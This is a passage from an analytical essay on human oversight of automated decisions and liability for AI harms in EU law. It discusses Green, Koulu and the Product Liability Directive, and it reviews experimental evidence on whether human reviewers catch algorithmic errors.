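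Wagner and Elish describe how human involvement can go wrong, and Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that it usually does. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other official documents from around the world that set out what people should do when governments use algorithms.

Twenty of the policies Green reviews restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Green thinks these restrictions achieve the least. In the most controversial public systems, a person already makes the final decision, and elsewhere even nominal human involvement is enough to avoid the restriction. A right to request human review after the decision comes too late to prevent the harm.

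Another 14 documents stress that officials keep their discretion to overrule the software. But most of the research Green cites suggests that people overrule it in the wrong cases. The last seven documents require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely. They suggest that the person must be able to overrule the algorithm, must understand it and must not depend on it. Green argues that each condition is either unlikely to improve decisions or extremely hard to meet.

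If Green is right, requiring human oversight also does harm by making a flawed system acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court acknowledged the software's imperfections but let judges use its scores in sentencing, as long as they kept discretion over how to use them. If judges cannot tell a good score from a bad one, the court relied on a safeguard that does not work. Green adds that vendors and agencies can then shift accountability for mistakes down to the staff who use the software.

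Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, similarly defended software that predicts which children may be at risk of neglect or abuse. They claimed it had few if any unintended bad effects because staff were willing to use their own discretion. Green reports some evidence against his own view, since one evaluation found that staff did override many of the algorithm's errors. His argument depends heavily on whether that result is an exception.

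Green also defines human oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result. This covers the caseworker judging her flagged claims, but not a supervisor who watches the refusal rate for a month and then stops the software, which is what Baum and Laux mean by oversight. Green's evidence therefore counts more against having a person sign off individual decisions than against everything the AI Act calls human oversight.

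### Justifying the system first

Green proposes "institutional oversight" of government algorithms, rather than banning them altogether or letting them decide alone. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm should play any part in the decision, and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The agency would publish this justification, and could use the algorithm only after democratic review and approval.

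The benefits agency might take 800 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows, and give half to caseworkers who see the score and half to caseworkers who don't. Suppose those without the score wrongly refuse 20 claims and those with it wrongly refuse 26. The agency could not then use the software this way, even if people signed the letters. Green also thinks governments should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the decision, even with a human involved, so some systems would be ruled out before any trial.

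This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can run such a trial when the cleaner cannot. Democratic approval is a weaker protection, because few voters claim housing support and a council that wanted to save money might approve harsh software by a comfortable majority. The proposal also applies only to governments, so the supermarket chain would not have to change anything. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is probably the nearest European equivalent, but no elected body has to approve it before the agency proceeds.

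### Why legislators like human oversight

If human oversight works as badly as Green thinks, its popularity needs explaining. In *Human Control over Automation*, Koulu (2020) looked for an explanation in three EU documents: the Commission's 2018 strategy on AI, the High-Level Expert Group's ethics guidelines, and an April 2019 Commission communication that took up the group's main points. She started from the solution they propose, human oversight, and worked back to the problem it implies.

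These documents describe AI systems as acting, learning and threatening human autonomy, but rarely mention the people who build and buy them. Presenting the technology as the threat makes a human seem the natural defence. However, the documents do not discuss whether overseers can do the job or what expertise they need. Koulu sees the old division between what humans and machines are better at in this approach, though later research on automation had largely abandoned it.

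She suggests that the human is there to make decisions legitimate, a role that does not necessarily depend on whether the oversight works. Lawyers are used to justifying decisions by pointing to a human decision-maker. Oversight is also fairly easy to enact, because legislators can create a right to it and engineers can add a button. A public argument about who gains power from automation would be much harder to hold.

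Koulu offers this only as a possibility, and three policy documents are weak evidence of legislators' motives. The AI Act has filled some of the gaps she found by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But she also warned that once human oversight is a legal concept, it becomes harder to question whether it was a good idea. That warning looks sound, since many lawyers are now busy working out what Article 14 requires.

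In a second article, *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (2020), Koulu warns that human oversight could become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting fundamental rights. For Koulu, what people contribute to legal decisions includes common sense, a sense of proportion, protection against gross miscarriages of justice, and an encounter with another person that lets people feel heard. Oversight can be judged by whether it provides these things, and a caseworker who sees only a score can hardly do so.

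### Humanwashing

Companies have a commercial reason to advertise a human in the loop. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. Humanwashing means using talk of a human in the loop to present a system as favourably as possible, without disclosing its possible downsides.

Critics trace part of the problem to the word "loop". In a remotely operated robot, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors, and a person can be part of that circuit. A decision to refuse housing support has no such circuit, because it is not normally sent back to the tax office and employers whose records were used to make it. Among colleagues, keeping someone in the loop just means keeping her informed. A company can therefore truthfully say that it has a human in the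 loop and let customers assume that this person controls the outcome.

Wilson and colleagues recommend asking whether the person helps train the system or make its decisions, what effect she is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence that she has it. The benefits agency could easily say that its caseworker helps decide claims, but it would struggle to show what difference she makes.

They do not measure how common humanwashing is, but propose surveys and fieldwork on what people in the loop actually do. Their objection to the metaphor seems overstated, since "in the loop" and "on the loop" distinguish systems by what happens when the person does nothing. The phrase misleads mainly when an organisation offers it as the whole description.

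### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of human oversight can reply that the sceptics object only to bad oversight. This is largely true of Wagner, whose criteria describe a good reviewer as well as a bad one. In a 2025 editorial, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute called for moving beyond simple human approval towards arrangements in which people and machines make up for each other's weaknesses, which is close to the case for oversight by design. The reply is weaker against Green, who argues that even the more demanding forms of review fail.

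Sceptics can add that the law will mostly produce bad oversight, because organisations usually buy the software to save time. Giving the caseworker 15 minutes for each flagged claim instead of five would triple the time she spends on them, and an inspector may never ask about the five-minute limit.

Removing the human can also remove a channel for complaint. The cleaner can telephone a caseworker, and a caseworker who takes several such calls may work out what the software is doing wrong. Wagner's account of Facebook supports this, because users had no way of knowing whether a person would look at their complaint. But the person who hears complaints does not have to be the one who signs the refusals. The cleaner would be better off with a separate complaints officer who had her payslips and time to read them.

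EU law weakens this reply further. Without a caseworker, the refusal would plainly be automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR would apply and the cleaner could usually ask for human intervention. So she might get a more careful hearing if the agency admitted that its software made the decision.

Regulators also share several of the sceptics' criteria, some of which the sceptics took from regulators. Wagner took the wording of his agency criterion from guidance that the European data protection authorities issued in 2017. That guidance called for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the available data. The EDPS paper of 2025 also covers time, training and working conditions. Neither text sets a minimum review time, so an agency with a five-minute limit can still claim to follow both.

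## The case for holding organisations and producers liable

A five-minute limit on reviewing each flagged claim saves the benefits agency money, but the families it wrongly refuses bear the cost. Supporters of organisational liability think that those who build, use and profit from a system, in this case the agency and its supplier, should compensate people for the harm it does, regardless of who was in the loop. An organisation that pays for its mistakes has a reason to prevent them, and it can usually judge better than a legislator whether that takes more staff, better software or a different threshold.

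### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the Commission to examine six options for dealing with damage caused by robots. Most were conventional, such as compulsory insurance modelled on car insurance, with a fund for cases that no policy covered. The last was to make the most sophisticated robots electronic persons "in the long run", so that the machines themselves would be liable. Parliament asked only for a study of this idea, and the same resolution stated that at the present stage "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

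The argument for electronic personhood applied the responsibility gap to compensation. If nobody could have foreseen what a learning robot did, a victim may find no one to sue, whereas an electronic person could always be sued. The law already treats companies as persons for this purpose without assuming that they have feelings. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood*, the Parliament was concerned with liability for robots and did not suggest that electronic personhood was the best solution.

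Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote the open letter against the proposed legal status for robots in March 2018. More than 150 experts had signed by mid-April, and they called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as Cuddy (2018) reported in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*. The signatories, whose letter Gizmodo quoted at length, thought the Parliament had overestimated even the most advanced robots. They also argued that neither existing kind of legal person was a suitable model, because a robot with the status of a human being would acquire human rights, and a robot, unlike a company, has no people who represent and direct it. They feared that the change would let manufacturers avoid responsibility, according to MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018).

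The argument about human rights is the weakest of these, since legislators can choose which rights and duties a legal person has. A company can own property and face lawsuits, but it cannot vote. Funding is a more serious difficulty. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report for the Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, gives the example of a self-driving car that is liable for its own accidents. Someone would have to give the car money or pay for its insurance. If the money runs out, victims will try to sue whoever benefits from the car. If there is always enough, victims are no better off than under existing insurance, and the car's legal personality is a formality.

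A group of governments set up the International Tin Council as a separate legal person to support the price of tin. When the price collapsed in the 1980s, the council could not pay its debts, and the British courts would not make the governments pay them. A robot manufacturer could avoid liability in much the same way if the robot were an electronic person with little money of its own.

The European Parliament dropped the idea in a later resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which states that harm from AI is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, so the law can make those people liable. Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul de Hert argued a month later that the Parliament had got this wrong, according to their research group, LSTS.

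Electronic personhood has since returned for a narrower case, AI agents that keep running with no owner, or none that anyone can identify. Maritime law lets claimants sue a ship itself, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests treating such agents similarly. But a court can seize and sell a ship, whereas an agent may own nothing and may have copies on other computers. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) objects that suing an AI system without assets would be pointless, and asks whose obligations would survive if two systems merged. The benefits software hardly raises the problem of a missing owner, because everyone knows who bought it.

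### Those who benefit should answer

*Responsibility and AI* (Yeung, 2019), commissioned by the Council of Europe, is the fullest European statement of the opposite view. It argues that debates about a responsibility gap focus on whether it is fair to blame someone and neglect the person harmed, who needs a remedy even if nobody deserves blame. Human rights law already works roughly this way, since a court can find that a state violated someone's rights without finding any particular official at fault.

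Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, also separates responsibility for past harm from responsibility for preventing it. A society can assign responsibility for past harm by requiring proof of bad intentions or of carelessness, by requiring no proof of fault, or by compensating victims through compulsory insurance. Yeung does not recommend one of these for every case, because they distribute risk differently between victims and companies and the choice is therefore partly political. Her guiding principle is reciprocity, that those who gain from a technology should bear its adverse consequences. The Council of Europe's *Focus on responsible AI* (2019) summarises the study in similar terms and mentions the "enormous profits" of the companies concerned.

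Profit is an awkward test for a benefits agency because such an agency makes no profit. Even for companies, the Expert Group found that benefit is often very hard to quantify. It therefore recommended that when several organisations run a system together, the one with more control over the risk should be liable. This test fits the cleaner's case better because the agency set the threshold and the time limit.

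The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI turned part of this thinking into treaty law. Article 9 requires each state to "adopt or maintain measures to ensure accountability and responsibility" for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law from AI systems. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies. When a system may significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that its use is documented and that people affected can get enough information to contest decisions the system made or substantially informed. That should include a refusal that a caseworker signed but based on a system's score.

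The convention sets no level of compensation and does not say who must pay. A state can comply by "maintaining" laws it already has, if they are good enough. States must apply the convention to their public authorities and to companies acting for them, but they have more freedom in how they deal with other private companies. The convention therefore covers the cleaner's agency more clearly than it covers a supermarket chain that uses hiring software.

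### Fault and strict liability

Under fault liability, a victim must normally prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her loss. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Many European countries apply it to people who keep something dangerous, such as a car or certain animals, on the ground that they created the risk and can insure against it.

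The Expert Group gives the example of a robot that carries heavy parts around a factory. When its sensors fail, it drives out of the gate and hits a passer-by. He cannot easily find out whether an engineer skipped an inspection or the sensors failed without warning. Under strict liability he would not need to know, because the factory would have to compensate him either way. The group wanted this rule for technology that can typically cause significant harm in public places, but not for smart kitchen appliances or for surgical robots in a closed operating theatre.

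For other systems, it recommended that organisations keep a duty to choose suitable technology, monitor it and maintain it. It also proposed that an organisation be at least as liable for an autonomous system as for an employee doing the same job. Suppose a bank's loan officers wrongly reject 5% of good applicants, its software wrongly rejects 4%, and comparable software on the market wrongly rejects 2%. At first, the software would be judged against the officers' error rate. Once software does better than people, it would be judged against comparable products the bank could be expected to use, so the bank could not defend itself by arguing that its officers made more errors.

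The Parliament's 2020 resolution likewise called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission instead proposed two directives in September 2022, one to update the liability of producers and one to help victims prove fault. Only the first became law.

### A claim under the new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability directive from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Producers' liability is strict, but a claimant must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

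Suppose a hospital gives a diabetic man an app that calculates his insulin doses, and a nurse approves each change remotely. After an update, the app mixes up two units for measuring blood sugar. The nurse approves the resulting overdose, and the man spends a week in intensive care.

The app counts as a product. Lawyers had long argued about whether software did, but the directive now explicitly includes it. The directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a phone or a remote server (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

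The man can sue the company that made the app and, if a faulty component caused the overdose, the company that made the component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, he can sue the company that stored and shipped the product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also be liable. According to EUbusiness, an online platform can be liable too in some circumstances.

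The hospital and the nurse are not on this list. He might sue the hospital under national law, but the directive does not make an organisation liable just for using a defective product. The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes him by arguing that the nurse should have noticed the mistake, because the directive rules out a reduction when a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. This is probably the directive's most useful rule for people in the loop, because it removes one of the manufacturer's reasons for blaming them.

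To prove a defect, the claimant must show that the app did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must take into account that a product may keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. This answers Matthias's argument about machines that learn, at least for compensation. The executive in his lift example still could not have claimed compensation, because missing a meeting is not damage under the directive.

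Most patients cannot inspect an app's code. If the man presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, but it can require the manufacturer to present technical material in an understandable form.

The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. An overdose caused by mixing up two units looks like an obvious malfunction. Once the claimant has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such damage is typically consistent with that defect.

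Some AI systems fail in less obvious ways. If claimants still face excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, they need only show that it is likely, and the court must presume it. How much this helps them depends on what national judges accept as likely, and there is no case law on this yet.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect while the product was under its control. Member states may remove this defence under certain conditions, and the Expert Group had advised against keeping it for digital technology. A company may therefore pay nothing for harm caused by an undiscoverable defect, which is the case that worried the Parliament in 2017.

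### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission's second proposal of September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, concerned victims who accuse an organisation of building or using an AI system carelessly. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes its subject as the disclosure of information and the burden of proof in claims based on fault. The proposal covered users of AI systems as well as producers, and any damage for which national law already gave compensation, including financial loss and discrimination, but it would not have created a new right to compensation.

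A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence and, if it refused, presumed that it had been careless. If a claimant showed that a bank had ignored its supplier's instructions and that this had probably influenced a credit score, the court would also have presumed, unless the bank rebutted it, that the bank's carelessness produced the score. The claimant would still have had to prove that the score caused her loss.

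The proposal left out an important group of cases, those in which damage followed from a human assessment and the AI system had only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned in the preamble that such damage could be traced to a person, so proving its cause was no harder than usual. This is close to the binary liability that Wagner criticises. A bank could have made a customer's claim more difficult by having an employee confirm each refusal, even if the employee never disagreed with the system's score.

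The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so in October. It explained that it foresaw no agreement between the Parliament and the member states, and said it would consider whether to try another proposal or approach. It was also promising at the time to reduce the regulatory burden on business, and industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive were sufficient.

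Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat guiding the proposal through the Parliament, was the most prominent objector to the withdrawal. He argued that it would leave legal uncertainty and a patchwork of national rules that benefited large technology companies. Consumer and civil society organisations, including the European consumer group BEUC, also called for new rules on AI liability. They had a strong case on access to evidence, but less reason to regret the loss of the proposal's treatment of human decisions, which would have left many people outside its protection.

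### One wrongly refused loan

Suppose a schoolteacher applies for a loan of €15,000 to replace her car. The bank's software confuses her with a woman of the same name who has unpaid debts, and the bank refuses. She borrows elsewhere for three years at 14% instead of 6%, which costs her about €2,000 more in interest.

She cannot recover this under the Product Liability Directive. The bank's software is a product and may well be faulty, but the directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and loss or corruption of data not used professionally. According to the preamble, pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim. Most wrong decisions about credit, work and benefits cause these kinds of harm.

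National law may help, depending on the country. French law on fault covers financial loss in principle. The main German provision protects interests such as health and property, so a claimant there who has lost only money usually needs another legal basis. In either country the teacher would have to find out what went wrong inside the bank. The AI Liability Directive might have given her access to the evidence, unless a loan officer had made the final assessment.

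Her best claim is probably under the GDPR, which gives a right to compensation for damage caused by an infringement. The bank used inaccurate data about her, and it escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. Data protection authorities can also fine the bank, but she receives none of the fine. If her data had been correct and only the software's assessment of her had been flawed, an infringement would be harder to identify.

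| Harm | New Product Liability Directive | Other possible claims |
|---|---|---|
| An app recommends an insulin overdose | Covered | Against the hospital under national law |
| Faulty backup software deletes family photographs | Covered, at least for the cost of recovering them | Against the seller under contract |
| A bank's error makes a loan more expensive | Not covered | GDPR, or fault under national law |
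| Hiring software rejects women more often | Not covered | Equality law |
| Software causes a wrong refusal of housing support | Not covered | An appeal, then the rules on claims against public bodies |

A person can therefore recover money more easily for a lost photograph than for a lost home, which is a strange result for laws inspired partly by worries about automated decisions. The gap is older than AI, since European product liability has always concentrated on physical safety rather than the kinds of harm people usually fear from a benefits office.

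### When the car drives itself

Self-driving cars cause physical harm, which is the kind liability law handles best. Three European countries have also changed the legal position of the person behind the wheel.

Under a French ordinance of April 2021, a driver is not criminally responsible for the car's manoeuvres while an automated system controls it and she uses the system as intended. If someone is killed or injured during that time, prosecutors can charge the manufacturer, but they must prove that it was at fault. The driver must take over when the system signals her to, and she becomes responsible again if she has not done so by the end of the handover period. Insurers continue to compensate injured pedestrians under a 1985 law, whether the driver or the system was in control.

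Germany's law of July 2021 covers cars that need no driver in approved areas. The keeper, meaning whoever operates the car at their own expense, is strictly liable and must insure it. The law also keeps a human on the loop by requiring a "technical supervisor", who can switch the car off remotely or approve a manoeuvre when the car cannot decide by itself. The supervisor does not have to watch the car all the time and is liable only for their own fault, which the keeper's insurance must also cover.

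The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role, the "authorised self-driving entity", for the company responsible for how a car drives itself. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be found guilty of offences such as dangerous driving for the way the car drives itself but must still insure it and respond to a request to take over. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. If the company withholds safety information from them or gives them false information, it commits a crime, and its managers may be guilty too. A 2018 act requires the insurer to compensate victims first and lets it recover the money from the manufacturer. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the 2024 act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

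The handover is critical under both the British and French rules. International technical rules for automated lane keeping let a car begin an emergency stop as little as 10 seconds after a takeover request. Drivers in the studies Wagner cites needed much longer to regain adequate control, so a driver could become responsible again before she can drive well. The German model avoids this problem by not depending on a driver, but it works only for a restricted group of vehicles.

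No comparable law protects the benefits caseworker. A law modelled on the British one might make the agency responsible for every refusal that follows the score, unless it had given her the payslips and enough time to read them. Her employer already pays for most of her mistakes, so the law would mainly protect her from being blamed for the software's error at a disciplinary hearing.

### Just culture in aviation

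Regulation 376/2014, which Wagner recommends as a model, separates learning about a mistake from punishing someone for it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and some other aviation staff must report certain safety incidents within 72 hours. Their employers must analyse the reports and act on any safety problem they find.

Under the regulation, an employer may not penalise staff on the basis of these reports, and a state should not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that it learned of only through a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. National criminal law also applies, so a pilot who reports a fatal mistake could still be prosecuted.

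Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline is liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on an international flight, up to a fixed limit, without proof of fault. It can avoid liability beyond that limit by showing that it was not negligent. A family can therefore receive compensation without proving that the pilot was incompetent, and other crews can learn from the pilot's report.

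A benefits office could copy this arrangement, but it would lack some of the conditions that make it work in aviation. Airlines fear crashes, and independent investigators examine them publicly. When a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant may move in with a relative, and no independent investigator examines the error. The office would therefore have to look for its mistakes, for instance by rechecking a sample of refusals, as well as protect staff who admit them.

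### The cost to useful systems

Critics of strict liability worry that it will discourage useful products. Suppose that among 10,000 patients, the insulin app prevents 40 overdoses that tired nurses would have caused, and causes five others. The company may have to compensate the five patients harmed, but the law does not reward it for preventing the other 40 overdoses. A hospital without the app pays for its nurses' overdoses only when patients can prove carelessness. Strict liability could therefore make the safer choice more expensive.

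This objection mainly shows that the two kinds of mistake should have similar consequences. The Expert Group likewise recommended that similar liability rules cover comparable risks. A legislator could achieve this by making hospitals more liable instead of making the company less liable. The company can also charge hospitals for preventing the 40 overdoses. If it did not have to compensate the other five patients, they would bear the losses from a system that makes everyone else safer.

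Small companies have a stronger complaint, since one large claim can ruin them. The Parliament's 2020 resolution repeatedly mentioned their interests, and the new directive lets the smallest software suppliers agree by contract that a larger customer will not recover the cost of a claim from them. Insurance also spreads the risk, but insurers have little accident data for pricing a new kind of product.

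Uncertainty about liability also costs companies money. Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo criticise the Expert Group for treating many different technologies as one category and for relying on an unclear line between high and low risk. A company that cannot tell which side of the line its product falls on may buy too much insurance or none. By the same reasoning, withdrawing the AI Liability Directive did not obviously help innovation, because companies still face different rules on fault across 27 countries.

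### Long supply chains

An AI product may combine a general model from one company, training data from another, an application from a third, and settings that the customer chose, so each party can blame the others. The directive deals with this by making every liable company responsible to the victim for the whole amount. If the diabetic man suffers €60,000 of damage, he can collect it all from the app's manufacturer, which can then try to recover a share from the company that supplied the faulty component. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the manufacturer bears the loss rather than the patient.

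The Expert Group wanted to go further for products sold as a bundle. If a victim could show that some part of the bundle had caused the harm but not which part, she could have sued all the companies that might be liable. This would have suited smart homes, where a fire alarm may fail because of its sensor, the app or the network connection.

Liability is weakest at the end of the chain, for the bank, employer or agency that uses the system. The directive does not cover these organisations unless they also make, import or substantially modify the product, and the Parliament's proposal to make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable never became law. Yet these organisations decide how much time a reviewer has. A software firm can reasonably say that its product was safe when a trained person had 15 minutes to check each result, and that its customer allowed only five. For the kinds of decision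 discussed here, a person who loses money usually has to sue the organisation that used the system, under the rules that the EU has harmonised least.

### Paying and being blamed

Compensation cannot do everything that blame does. The cleaner may want the agency to admit that it treated her badly, and a settlement without an admission gives her only money. A company can also treat compensation as a business expense. If a longer review would cost €500,000 a year and wrong decisions lead to €100,000 a year in payments, the company saves €400,000 a year by keeping the shorter review and letting the harm continue. Since many victims never claim, the payments will often be lower than the harm.

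Public agencies have an even weaker incentive, because taxpayers provide the money and the minister may have left office before a court orders payment. An agency's director does not pay personally when it loses a case. She may care about her reputation or her budget, but liability alone does not guarantee that anyone who could have prevented the harm will bear the consequences.

Defenders can accept this and add personal responsibility for things an individual can control. The UK's offences for company managers apply to false or missing safety information, which a manager can control, and not to every accident. A similar rule could punish an agency director who hid a known fault from the courts. This seems fairer than blaming the caseworker who clicked "refuse", and the people harmed would not have to wait for compensation until somebody found a culprit.

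## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Much of the disagreement about human oversight is factual. Green thinks that reviewers of automated decisions usually fail, while supporters of oversight by design think that reviewers can succeed given the time, information and training. Researchers have tested reviewers in several professions, with mixed results. Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake, letting a wrong output through or overturning a right one, and separating the two makes the results easier to interpret.

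### Counting both mistakes

Suppose a bank's software recommends accepting or refusing 240 mortgage applications a month, and a loan officer reviews every recommendation. The software is wrong 5% of the time. The officer corrects 30% of its wrong recommendations and overturns 2% of its right ones.

The officer corrects, on average, 3.6 of the software's 12 errors, but he also overturns about 4.6 of its 228 correct recommendations. The bank ends up with about 13 errors instead of 12, even though the officer is 15 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one.

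More generally, let N be the number of cases, e the machine's error rate, d the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and f the chance that he overturns a right one. Review then removes

N[e·d − (1 − e)·f]

errors, and a negative result means that it adds them. Review breaks even when f = e·d/(1 − e), which is about 1.6% in the example. If the officer overturned only one right recommendation in 100, he would do a little good. At one in 50 he does a little harm.

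Equivalently, review reduces errors only if d is more than (1 − e)/e times f.

| Machine's error rate (e) | How many times larger than f must d be? | Break-even f if d is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 20% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 20% |

Reviewing therefore gets harder as the software improves. The loan officer would reduce errors if the software were wrong in 10% of cases, but he could add errors if the bank then switched to a better version, even if he worked in the same way.

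The formula gives all errors equal weight, though they are rarely equally bad. If the officer's 3.6 corrections mostly save families from losing a home, and his 4.6 mistakes mostly cost the bank a little interest, the review may well be worth having. The formula also applies only when there are two possible outputs, so that rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. When there are more, as in medicine, a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

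### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested reviewers from two of the professions the AI Act focuses on most. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe their experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and the centre published the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, in 2025.

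The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for a job. Each also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. They therefore knew how every applicant would perform, whereas a real bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

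They then trained AI models to predict these results from the applicants' characteristics. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left both out, which reduced accuracy from about 92% to about 85%. The researchers did not check these figures on a separate set of applicants, so the true accuracy may be lower.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Roughly a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one. Those with an AI saw the grade it gave each applicant and how each characteristic contributed to it. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each participant's pay depended partly on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

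The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when an AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and those who had an AI earned no more than those without one.

The advice still affected who was successful. Without an AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals with the generic AI made more than 5,700 choices in total, and a slight influence is easy to overlook in any single one.

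The EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the centre that ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less clear, because the generic AI would probably have discriminated more against women if it had decided alone. The professionals ignored much of its advice, which seems to have reduced the effect of its bias. They reduced the effect of the fair AI's advice in the same way.

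A reviewer who disagrees with the machine 45% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, adds errors whenever the machine is right more than half the time, because d and f are then equal and the formula reduces to N·d(2e − 1). Gaudeul and colleagues did not report d and f separately, so this is only a rough reading of their result, but it would explain why their participants lost money by using their own judgement.

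The participants were real professionals, but their task was artificial. Skill at adding numbers is a poor guide to performance in most jobs, no applicant's career depended on the outcome, and the professionals earned only about €5 each. In later interviews, 13 of them said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would not challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well, which makes it hard for reviewers to learn which of their disagreements with the AI were mistakes.

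### Wrong advice about mammograms

In other experiments, people follow the machine too readily. The EDPS cites *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

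When the machine's suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the mammograms, and the most experienced for about 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

In the formula's terms, d and f were both about 20% for the least experienced group, so they disagreed with the AI about as often when it was right as when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, d was about 46% and f about 18%. At those rates, they would improve on an AI system only if it was wrong more than about 28% of the time.

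The result counts against the common assumption that a well-qualified reviewer will recognise a bad recommendation. It does not justify dismissing radiologists, because the boundaries between BI-RADS categories are blurred, and choosing the neighbouring category is a much smaller mistake than missing a cancer.

### Deference to machines or to advice?

The radiologists might have been just as easily misled by a colleague. Strictly defined, automation bias means trusting a machine more than an equally good human adviser, so testing for it requires comparing the two. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) did this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*.

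In the first experiment, 605 participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also tested for selective adherence, a tendency to follow advice when it agrees with stereotypes about the person concerned. Participants showed this tendency about as strongly with the human expert as with the algorithm.

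The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed no automation bias either, but they also showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the experiment shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so officials may just differ from other people. If the scandal was the cause, the effect may wear off as officials forget it or retire.

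The remedy depends on why the reviewer accepted a wrong recommendation, though the reason makes no difference to an applicant who is wrongly turned down. A warning about the limits of algorithms will not do much for a reviewer who would accept any confident recommendation, from a person or a machine, or who accepts this one because she already thought the same.

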